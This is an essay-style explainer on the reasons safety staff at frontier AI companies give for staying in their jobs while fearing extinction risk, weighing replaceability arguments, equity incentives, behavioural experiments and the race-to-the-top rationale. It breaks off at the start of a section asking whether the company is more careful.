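# How safety staff at AI companies justify staying, and when the justifications are sound

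## Who the safety staff are and what they say about the risk

Frontier AI companies, often called "labs" in the field, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three employ safety staff to reduce the models' risks. Some of these staff say publicly, under their own names, that the technology their employer builds could kill everyone, and they stay in their jobs. Researchers have argued for years about whether it makes sense to believe this and stay. The argument reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest and colleagues who were staying agreed with him.

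### What they do and what they earn

Safety staff do several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitors that stop people from misusing it, evaluation teams test what it can do and how it behaves, and safety policy staff write the rules for when the company may train or release a new model. Capabilities staff make the models stronger. Coxon was one of them. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Evan Hubinger, who answered him in public, leads research at Anthropic on how to steer and control future AI systems, according to Mint. Several employees who spoke up that month have the title "technical staff", which doesn't show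 whether they work on safety or capabilities.

Both groups earn a salary and equity, which is company shares given as pay. The shares usually vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually on a schedule, so someone who leaves two years into a four-year grant typically keeps half and forfeits the rest. Many grants are options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set when the grant is made.

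Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. According to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, the company's option holders could buy shares at an average of $2.91 at the end of September and had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, so they would have kept it if they had left that day, though its value still depended on how the company did. They would have lost the other $46 billion or so.

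IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* puts the combined stake of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Early hires hold far more than recent ones. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra, which counts only vested equity and includes former employees, estimates about 2,800. The company's filing gives no individual sums, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safety staff hold.

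Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. But some of the money is meant to be given away. Anthropic matches vested shares that employees pledge to donate, three to one for those hired before 17 May 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

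### What they say about the danger

The most quoted statement is Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger's job is roughly to find a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that he believed his employer, Anthropic, was doing what it could, but that he and his colleagues still had no such plan and he did not think they were clearly on track to have one.

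The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder* quotes Samuel Marks, a senior Anthropic researcher, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something about as bad. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said this fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not give a probability for literal extinction, but he thought humanity would need a good deal of luck to come through at the present pace. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

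Soon afterwards Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with twelve present and former employees of the three companies on frominside.ai. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Irving (2026) also gave an estimate of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to distrust what she said because the company pays her. Punto Informatico, in *Superintelligenza artificiale*, called this the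 most honest answer in the series.

Palisade admits that these twelve interviewees are not a representative sample. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The only one of the twelve from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company.

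Still, 10% is not an unusual estimate among researchers who answer surveys on the subject. In December 2024, AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers about the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, SMARTmania reported, from 1,489 people, though only about a tenth of those contacted responded. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". The two results need not conflict, because a researcher may give a sizeable probability when asked for one and still not count extinction among their biggest worries.

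Some specialists also interpret the recent incidents differently. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the break-ins by AI agents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Whoever is right, the puzzle about staying arises for anyone who believes the figure and keeps the job.

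### Reasons and motives

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous fault in a model a month before release. If a colleague would have found it a week later, her impact is that the company learns of the fault a week sooner, however skilled her work. If nobody else would have found it, her impact is preventing all the harm it would have done.

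Staff who stay give three main reasons, and each is a claim about counterfactual impact.

- **"If I left, someone else would do my job."** The company would fill the post, perhaps with somebody who cares less about safety. Leaving would therefore slow nothing down, because the person is replaceable: someone else would do the same work.
- **"Better us than a less careful company."** Somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one company decides. It is safer for people who take the danger seriously to be in front than to hand the lead to people who do not.
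- **"I can do more from the inside."** Employees can study unreleased models, repair faults in them and object to bad decisions before they take effect. Outsiders learn of those models late and have less say over them.

Nanda combines two of these answers. He said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk of extinction, and that the companies will not stop building these systems just because he leaves.

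Whether a reason for staying is good is a separate question from whether it motivates the person who gives it, and the answers can differ. For example, four evaluators might all say, "I stay because I catch dangerous faults before release."

Ruth has caught several faults that nobody else was in a position to catch, and she would resign if the company cut off her access to unreleased models. Her reason for staying is good, and it is what keeps her there. Tom's record is just as strong, but he stays because half his shares have yet to vest, and he would stay even if the work were useless. He gives a good reason too, but it is a rationalisation, which he found after he had already chosen to stay. Helen believes that managers hold back a release when she reports a fault. They actually file her reports unread, and she would leave if she knew, so her reason is bad but does keep her there. Paul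 gives the same reason as Helen, and his reports also go unread. When a colleague tells him so, he switches within the week to saying that a less careful rival would otherwise win. His first reason was bad and never kept him there, because he stays for his salary and his friends on the team.

The four sound alike to an outsider. An outsider with a record of what their reports changed could tell Ruth and Tom from Helen and Paul without knowing what any of them thinks. Telling Ruth from Tom is harder because it requires knowing what each would do if their reason for staying no longer held. Real people will often be a mixture of the two. If Thomas means his remark about his equity, he isn't staying for the money, but the remark doesn't show whether his staying does any good.

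### What evidence there is about these employees

Most of the public record concerns what employees believe about AI, and much less of it concerns why they stay. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed a public statement on slowing the pace of development. On 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and Fortune (2026) later gave the total as more than 1,300. The signatures are decent evidence that these employees are worried, but they don't show why they keep their jobs.

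The news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling the newest models could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. In a conversation transcribed by Cockatoo, the journalist Karen Hao said she had interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives for her book on the company.

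The journalist Jasmine Sun has come closest to explaining why researchers at frontier companies do this work. She interviews them off the record, for an hour each, about their broad views on AI. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that many expect mass job losses and some think AI might kill everyone, yet they keep building it. The motives she reports are optimism about what AI will do for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and a wish to secure their own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass". A few don't care whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that they didn't, but Sun doubts that this view is common.

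The three reasons that safety staff give in public do not include a wish to secure their own future. People may be franker off the record. But Sun spoke to researchers in general, not safety staff in particular, and nobody else can check what they told her, so her interviews cannot show that safety staff privately share the motive.

No known survey or interview study measures self-justification among safety staff at these companies, or their cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has surveyed employees on a related subject, what stops them from speaking up, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, and plans a report from an anonymous survey on their concerns. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects interviews on respondents' beliefs about what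 to expect from AI and what mistakes the safety community has made.

The closest studies are of computer science students and AI ethics workers rather than safety staff. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) asked computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches. The most common explanations for their level of concern, given by 18% of respondents, fell under "moral disengagement", which means detaching one's moral standards from one's actions to feel less guilt. Among students who had some concern about a practice and had applied to a company engaged in it, only 55% said explicitly that they were less likely to apply there. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) interviewed 25 AI ethics workers at technology companies and found that those who spoke out against potential harms took on significant personal risk. Neither group was deciding whether to leave an employer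 whose product they thought might end the human race, so any confident account of how safety staff think is, for now, an extrapolation.

Better evidence about the staff's motives would still not show whether their reasons for staying are good. C. S. Lewis made this distinction in a 1940s essay called *Bulverism*. He invented a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute an opponent, only assume that the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that the explanation is of interest only after someone has shown the error. He gave the example of a man who does his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the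 figures, because studying the man's psychology can't settle it.

Bulver's method of dismissing a view by pointing to its holder's motives can be used against anyone in this dispute. A critic can say that Hubinger stays for the shares. Hubinger's defenders can say that the critic is bitter at never having been hired, or that a colleague who resigned has to believe in the danger to justify what he gave up. Any of these may be true, but none of them shows whether a safety researcher's departure would make extinction more or less likely. To find that out, one has to ask what would happen to the work if the researcher left.

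## "If I left, someone else would do my job"

Suppose a safety researcher fears that her employer's models could kill everyone, and suspects that her own work is helping to build them. Alignment research can do this, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product, and the product pays for the next model. She might defend her job like this:

1. If I left, the company would fill my post.
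2. The new person would do about the same work as I do.
3. So the harm my work does would happen anyway, and my staying adds little to it.

This is the replaceability argument, which is much older than the AI companies. Bernard Williams gave the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with far more zeal. Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, it seems George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the fact that the job would set George to work against the commitments he had built his life around.

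The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his example, a scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same argument would excuse hired killers and police torturers, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs, and few of us would take it seriously from them. But he thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

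*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies the argument to good work as well as bad. In its example, a graduate called Sophie could become a charity doctor and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient doctor would save nine, so her real contribution is one life a week. She could instead become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give away most of her salary. Another engineer in that job would produce about as much carbon dioxide but donate very little. MacAskill concludes that taking the job leaves nobody worse off and the people she donates to much better off.

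This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to safety staff. If Sophie quit, her replacement would do the same harm but wouldn't make her donations, which are the good she does. A safety researcher who gives away her shares can make the same argument about that money. But most of the good that safety staff claim to do comes from the job itself, so a replacement would do some of it too.

### What one researcher adds

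Let r be the chance that someone else would fill the post. Write C for the researcher's contribution to capabilities, counted as harm, and C′ for what her replacement would contribute. Then:

Added harm = (1 − r) × C + r × (C − C′)

If an employee's post would stay empty after she left, everything she contributes is extra. If someone would fill it, only the difference between the two people counts. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives C − rC′, where C is her contribution, C′ is her replacement's, and r is the probability that the post is filled. Likewise, if S is the good her safety work does and S′ is the good her replacement's would do, the added good is S − rS′.

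Suppose Maya is an alignment researcher. Each year her work does 10 units of harm by speeding up capabilities and 8 units of good, on the same scale, by making models safer. If she left, there would be a 90% chance that the company would replace her with someone much like her. The harm she adds by staying is then 10 − 0.9 × 10, or 1 unit.

Maya's added good is 8 − 0.9 × 8, or 0.8 units, because her replacement would do safety work too. It would be a mistake for her to weigh the full 8 units against her 1 unit of added harm and decide that her job does far more good than harm. Because r reduces her harm and her good by the same proportion, her job still does slightly more harm than good, as it did before she thought about replacements, but both amounts are a tenth as large.

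This holds for any numbers as long as the replacement would do the same work. The net effect is then (1 − r) × (S − C), so a higher r shrinks the effect but can't change it from negative to positive. Replaceability by itself can therefore make a harmful job nearly harmless, but it can't make the job a good one.

The mistake is easy to make. A critique of MacAskill on the practical ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre observed that people who earn money in finance to give it away can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while responsibility for the harm is shared and so feels lighter.

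To justify the claim "my harm is replaceable but my good is not", Maya needs a separate argument about how her replacement would differ from her. The table keeps her own figures at 10 and 8 and varies what would happen if she left.

| If Maya left | Added harm | Added good | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would fill the post (r = 0) | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 90% chance of someone just like her | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
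| 90% chance of someone half as productive at everything | 5.5 | 4.4 | −1.1 |
| 90% chance of someone who speeds up capabilities just as much but does half the safety work | 1 | 4.4 | +3.4 |

Being good at her job doesn't strengthen Maya's case for staying if she is equally good at safety and capabilities work. In the third row she is twice as productive as her replacement, and the balance of harm to good is the same as when nobody would replace her. Her case is stronger if she is better at safety in particular, or has different values from her replacement. She might keep quiet about a method that would speed up the next model, or insist on investigating a fault that a less worried colleague would let pass. If her replacement would have pushed capabilities harder, doing, say, 12 units of harm to her 10, her added harm is 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8. The negative result means that her presence prevents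 harm, as George's would have at the weapons laboratory.

Some safety staff can probably make this case. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, says that safety roles can be very hard to fill because they need a lot of skill, often years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. But a post that is hard to fill has a low r, so more of the harm, as well as the good, depends on the person who holds it. A researcher who says both "nobody else could do this" and "someone else would do it anyway" must be talking about different parts of her work. That's possible, since plenty of engineers might be able to make a model more useful, while few could find out whether it is deceiving its testers. She would still need to show that her own work divides up this way.

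### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours did more than anyone to spread the replaceability argument among people choosing a career. In July 2015 it published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, and apologised for how it had presented the argument. Some people were using the argument to ignore the harm in a job they wanted, and others to ignore the good they would do at an effective charity. 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version, and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It worried that it had put people off valuable work, including work at 80,000 Hours.

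Its main objection was that replaceability shows a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If Maya's r were 0.5, half of her harm would remain, which would still be large if the total were large.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours published *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?*, which advised against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for people who expect someone else to take the job if they don't. In its June 2023 advice on AI companies, 80,000 Hours said that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many roles that did this, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. It also said it was really unclear how these jobs fitted its framework for harmful work.

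The August 2024 version is tougher. 80,000 Hours now recommends avoiding most roles outside safety unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about it as a force for good. It also says, in a section the 2023 version lacked, that the replaceability argument "isn't that strong". It still recommends targeted safety roles, because it thinks many of them reduce risk even when the company as a whole increases it. That reason doesn't depend on the harm being replaceable.

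For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities, and published the 11 replies. The respondents disagreed. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. This respondent thought the benefits of having another safety-minded person in the field were likely to be much larger than that effect. Another argued, in effect, that researchers are not interchangeable, because AI is a small field in which top researchers account for a large part of all progress. It therefore matters a great deal what very talented people choose to work on.

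The 1/6,000 figure is easy to confuse with replaceability. A replaceable person makes no difference because someone else would step in, while a person who is one of thousands makes a small difference. Glover distinguished the two and illustrated the second with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still lose their whole lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, however small that is.

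The same calculation works for AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, as some safety staff estimate, that all of this risk comes from capabilities research, and that 6,000 researchers share it equally. Each researcher then adds about a one in 60,000 chance of killing eight billion people, or roughly 133,000 deaths on average. None of these assumptions is accurate, but the calculation shows that a small share of an enormous harm can also be enormous. People who accept the 10% figure therefore can't dismiss their own part just because it is a small fraction. The respondent who gave the figure didn't dismiss their part, but weighed it against benefits. To outweigh that harm, the benefits would have to be very large, and they too come from one person among many.

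### Whether the company would fill the post

The simple argument assumes that a company has a fixed number of posts and that each departure leads to exactly one hire. In 2015, 80,000 Hours gave reasons to doubt this. The company might not find anyone else at the same salary, and whoever got the job was presumably the top candidate, so the next best may be much worse. The 80,000 Hours review of AI companies adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, in which case another willing applicant means more work gets done.

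A defender can answer that researchers need chips to run experiments, so a company with too few chips gains little from one more researcher. That may be right for some teams. Joining them would then do less harm, but also less good, because safety research needs chips too.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a person and their replacement, because one replacement leads to another. If Maya leaves and the company hires someone from a government institute that tests AI models, the institute has a post to fill, and then so does the university lab it recruits from. Much of the loss may end up far from the company. Similarly, if Maya takes a job, the runner-up is free to work somewhere else. *Replaceability with differing priorities* adds that the people she displaces may not share her aims. A runner-up who cares about safety might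 do good at a non-profit, while one who doesn't might strengthen a rival's models.

Hardly anyone has the information needed to work all this out for a single post. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. For someone already in the job, the closest available answer is what happened when a colleague left.

Several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in spring 2024. 80,000 Hours recounts that they cited a lack of support and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. Some of the work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI did not simply refill the posts. So a company may replace safety staff less readily than it replaces the people who make its models stronger. If so, a safety researcher who wants to stay can argue that nobody would do her job if she left, which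 is a better argument than saying someone else would.

### Doing harm with one's own hands

So far, only the amount of harm a person adds has counted, but many people think it also matters who does the harm. 80,000 Hours points out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. The victim dies either way, and r is as close to 1 as it could be.

Williams had this in mind with George, though he didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by killing one man. If Jim refuses, soldiers will kill all 20. Williams thought Jim should probably kill the man, but he complained that utilitarians find this answer too obvious, when anyone in Jim's position ought to find it terrible.

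MacAskill has two replies to the objection about integrity. Some people have no deep commitment against the job, so they don't betray one by taking it. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company may really want to protect the climate, and if taking the job would protect it better, she should change her mind. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for his family's capitalist firm but did it to pay for Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

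That reply suits safety staff fairly well, because they are usually committed to reducing the risk and don't object to all contact with AI companies. But it only works if the job does reduce the risk, so it still matters what the person adds. The reply suits capabilities staff less well, because they are building the thing they fear.

Oskar Schindler is MacAskill's example of someone who was right to do a harmful job. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Glover imagined a weapons scientist with a similar plan, who works just hard enough to avoid being sacked. He warned that someone who lies at work every day may struggle to keep the habit out of the rest of their life, and may come to despise themselves. Most safety staff don't need to deceive anyone, since their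 employers pay them to make the models safer. Someone who took a capabilities job to slow the work down would be in the scientist's position.

Even people who reject utilitarianism usually accept that a large enough benefit can justify some harm. In its article on harmful jobs, 80,000 Hours reads the philosophical literature as requiring benefits roughly 100 times larger than the harm, though the figure is 10 times on some views and more than 1,000 on others. If the harm is a side effect and not the means to the benefit, two to five times may be enough. Speeding up capabilities is usually a side effect of alignment research, so this lower range applies to Maya. Even in the most favourable row of her table, which uses numbers she made up, the good she does is 4.4 times the harm, which is within that range but below the top of it.

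### If everyone reasoned this way

A natural reply to Maya is to ask what would happen if everyone thought like her. If every worried researcher refused to work for these companies, the companies might have to slow down. But if each researcher takes the job because another would, nobody refuses.

Glover didn't think this reply worked as it stands. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the question must describe the act fully. Here, the full description is that the scientist works on chemical weapons when an equally qualified person would do so if he refused. If everyone in exactly that situation took the job, the result would be no worse than if one of them did. So once the act is fully described, "what if everyone did it?" has the same answer as "what if I do it?" Leaving out how other people will behave can change the answer, but following that answer can be disastrous.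 For example, it might imply that a country in a nuclear stand-off should disarm alone because things would be better if everyone disarmed.

The objection has more force when it is about groups. Maya may be right that the company would replace her. Forty of her colleagues may each be right about themselves too. It doesn't follow that the company could replace all forty if they left together, because it would have to find forty people with the same rare skills at once. For one person r might be 0.9, and for the whole group it might be 0.3. So whether Maya is replaceable depends partly on whether her decision goes together with other people's, a point that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to work at Anthropic, has raised about his own choice. (A whole company can apply the same reasoning to its rivals, which is how "better us than a less careful company" begins.)

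Resignations may also have an effect only once enough people resign. Suppose that the company delays a model by 20 weeks for every 20 people who resign. The first 19 resignations then change nothing, and the 20th causes the whole delay. Someone who doesn't know how many others have resigned should count her own resignation as causing an average delay of one week. Kagan (2011) discusses the general pattern, in which many people together produce a bad result although no one person's action seems to make a difference.

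Glover himself put more weight on side effects. Refusing a job on principle can make the work a little less respectable among colleagues, and it lets a person campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. One of the anonymous respondents to 80,000 Hours similarly argues that taking capabilities jobs undermines the effect conscientious people could have if they all refused them. Glover conceded that side effects won't always settle the matter, for example when a scientist has little influence, a large family and no other job offers.

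Others think the objection is really about fairness, which the formula leaves out. Class notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) argue against Glover that it can be unfair not to do your part even when your part makes no difference to the result. On that view, a researcher who takes a well-paid job that her friends turned down on principle may be treating them unfairly, even if her presence doesn't change the models.

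According to the notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's essay also discusses the worry that if the argument became popular, people would use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour, and considers, as a possible solution, sharing it only with the few who understand it. Forty years later, 80,000 Hours came close to agreeing when it wrote in its apology that it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

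### When people use it as an excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else might do the bad thing anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters paid to keep alive any that participants saved. When people decided alone, 45.9% were willing to let a mouse die for ten euros or less. Other participants acted as sellers. Each had a mouse, which died if the seller agreed a price with a buyer. With one seller and one buyer, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept ten euros or less. In a market of nine sellers and seven buyers, 75.9% were.

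Nearly all of the increase in this study had already appeared with one seller and one buyer, where nobody else could step in. People still often cite the study as evidence for the excuse, because a seller in the larger market knows that the buyer can go to someone else. The study also had people in the markets trade over several rounds, while those who decided alone chose once. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir separated the effect of repetition from that of the market in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, they found that repetition, not the market, caused the decline.

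A later experiment by Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), is much closer to the replaceability argument. In one condition, each participant chose alone between money and the life of one mouse. In the other, eight people chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups. The same effect appeared when the loss fell on a charity, and it grew when people played a second time. People's beliefs about whether they were pivotal, meaning that their choice would decide the outcome, explained much of the effect.

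This shows that people act on the argument, but the participants may have been right to do so. If each of the other seven has a 50% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is 1 in 128. Refusing then costs ten euros and has less than a 1% chance of saving any mice. Someone who cares only about the result could take the money without deceiving themselves.

Bartling and Özdemir come closest to separating reasoning from excuses, in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared situations in which turning down a selfish option prevented the harm with situations in which another participant could then take it. People were more likely to act selfishly when someone else could do it instead (the "replacement excuse"), but only where no social norm already classed the selfish act as immoral.

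If people were only weighing consequences, the norm shouldn't have made this difference, because someone else could step in either way. They seem to use the argument only when they aren't sure the act is wrong. People who worry about AI have no settled norm against working for a frontier company, and the 11 anonymous experts disagreed even about capabilities jobs. The experiment would therefore lead us to expect the excuse here, although its participants were playing for small sums and had no careers at stake.

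## "Better us than a less careful company"

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says they left because they felt the leadership wasn't taking the dangers seriously, and he has called the years since "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Starting another AI company may seem an odd response to fearing AI. The usual defence, as NDTV puts it, is that somebody will get there anyway, so the "responsible one" had better arrive first. The argument has four premises:

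1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not this company takes part.
2. This company is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead.
3. If this company leads, its care will make a catastrophe less likely.
4. By taking part, it doesn't speed up the race so much that the added danger outweighs the benefit of its care.

If all four are true, the world is safer with the company than without it. Amodei (2026) makes this case best in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. By a "Race to the Top", he means that he wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He denies that it means building safe AI before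 others can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. On this version of the argument, Anthropic's care can help even if another company leads.

### What the premises have to add up to

Let q be the added chance that the careful company leads because it takes part. Let p_careful be the risk of catastrophe if it leads, p_other the risk if another company does, and d the risk that a faster race adds. Taking part makes the world safer only if:

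q × (p_other − p_careful) > d

Suppose q is 0.2, and the risk is 30% under the other company and 20% under the careful one. The gain is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points. If the faster race adds more than 2 points of risk, the world would have been safer without the careful company.

A small change in everyone's behaviour could mean that the careful company raises the total risk by taking part. Suppose one more competitor makes every company test a little less, and each company's risk rises by a tenth, from 30% to 33% for the less careful companies and from 20% to 22% for the careful one. If the careful company has a 20% chance of leading, the total risk is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 33 = 30.8%. Had it stayed out, the risk would have been 30%.

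Amodei's race to the top works in the other direction. If the careful company's example cut the others' risk from 30% to 28%, and nobody sped up, the total risk would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 28 = 26.4%, a reduction of 3.6 points instead of 2.

The overall level of danger doesn't affect the result. Risks of 60% and 50% give the same 2 points as risks of 30% and 20%, so an employee can't justify or condemn the company just by saying how frightening AI is.

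The two kinds of staff also affect different terms of the inequality. Capabilities staff mainly raise q, and d along with it. Safety staff mainly lower p_careful, and p_other too if rivals adopt their methods. A safety researcher might therefore reduce risk even at a company that should never have existed, while a capabilities researcher's justification depends much more on the whole argument being right.

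One capabilities employee at Anthropic has said publicly that he works there because he thinks it reduces existential risk on net. He also puts the chance that this is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%. These views are consistent if he thinks the harm would be less than three times as large as the good, because a 75% chance of doing good would then outweigh a 25% chance of doing harm.

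With the numbers above, suppose there is a 75% chance that the faster race adds only 0.5 points of risk, which leaves Anthropic with a net benefit of 1.5 points, and a 25% chance that it adds 6.5 points, which leaves a net harm of 4.5 points. The expected benefit and harm then cancel out exactly. If the harm in the bad case were any larger, the company would do more harm than good on average, even though it would still probably be doing good. So to settle whether he should stay, he would have to say how large "immensely" is compared with the good he hopes to do, in addition to giving the 25% figure.

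### Would somebody build it anyway?

The first premise is fairly safe if "anyway" means "eventually". Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, a rival would probably reach the same point within months.

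But Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic couldn't gain that much time by stopping alone. If all the American companies stopped together, they might gain some of it, but a Chinese company could then take the lead, which is one of the outcomes Amodei most wants to avoid.

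Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies have reason to build. He also pointed out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which weakens any suggestion that it is only keeping up with others.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing down AI's ability to improve itself would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, objected that by this logic nothing can make the company stop. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It argues that Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival will never slow down.

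The September essay gave some reason to doubt that prediction. Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too. President Trump then rejected the proposal, and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook".

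Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. That makes it harder to say that the rivals don't want to slow down. A defender can still say that nothing obliges them to, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help. But an employee who relies on "they would never agree" now needs to know how hard her company has tried to reach an agreement. According to ITHome, Zarkesh, a researcher who recently left Anthropic, thinks the company trusts its rivals too little.

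### Is this company more careful?

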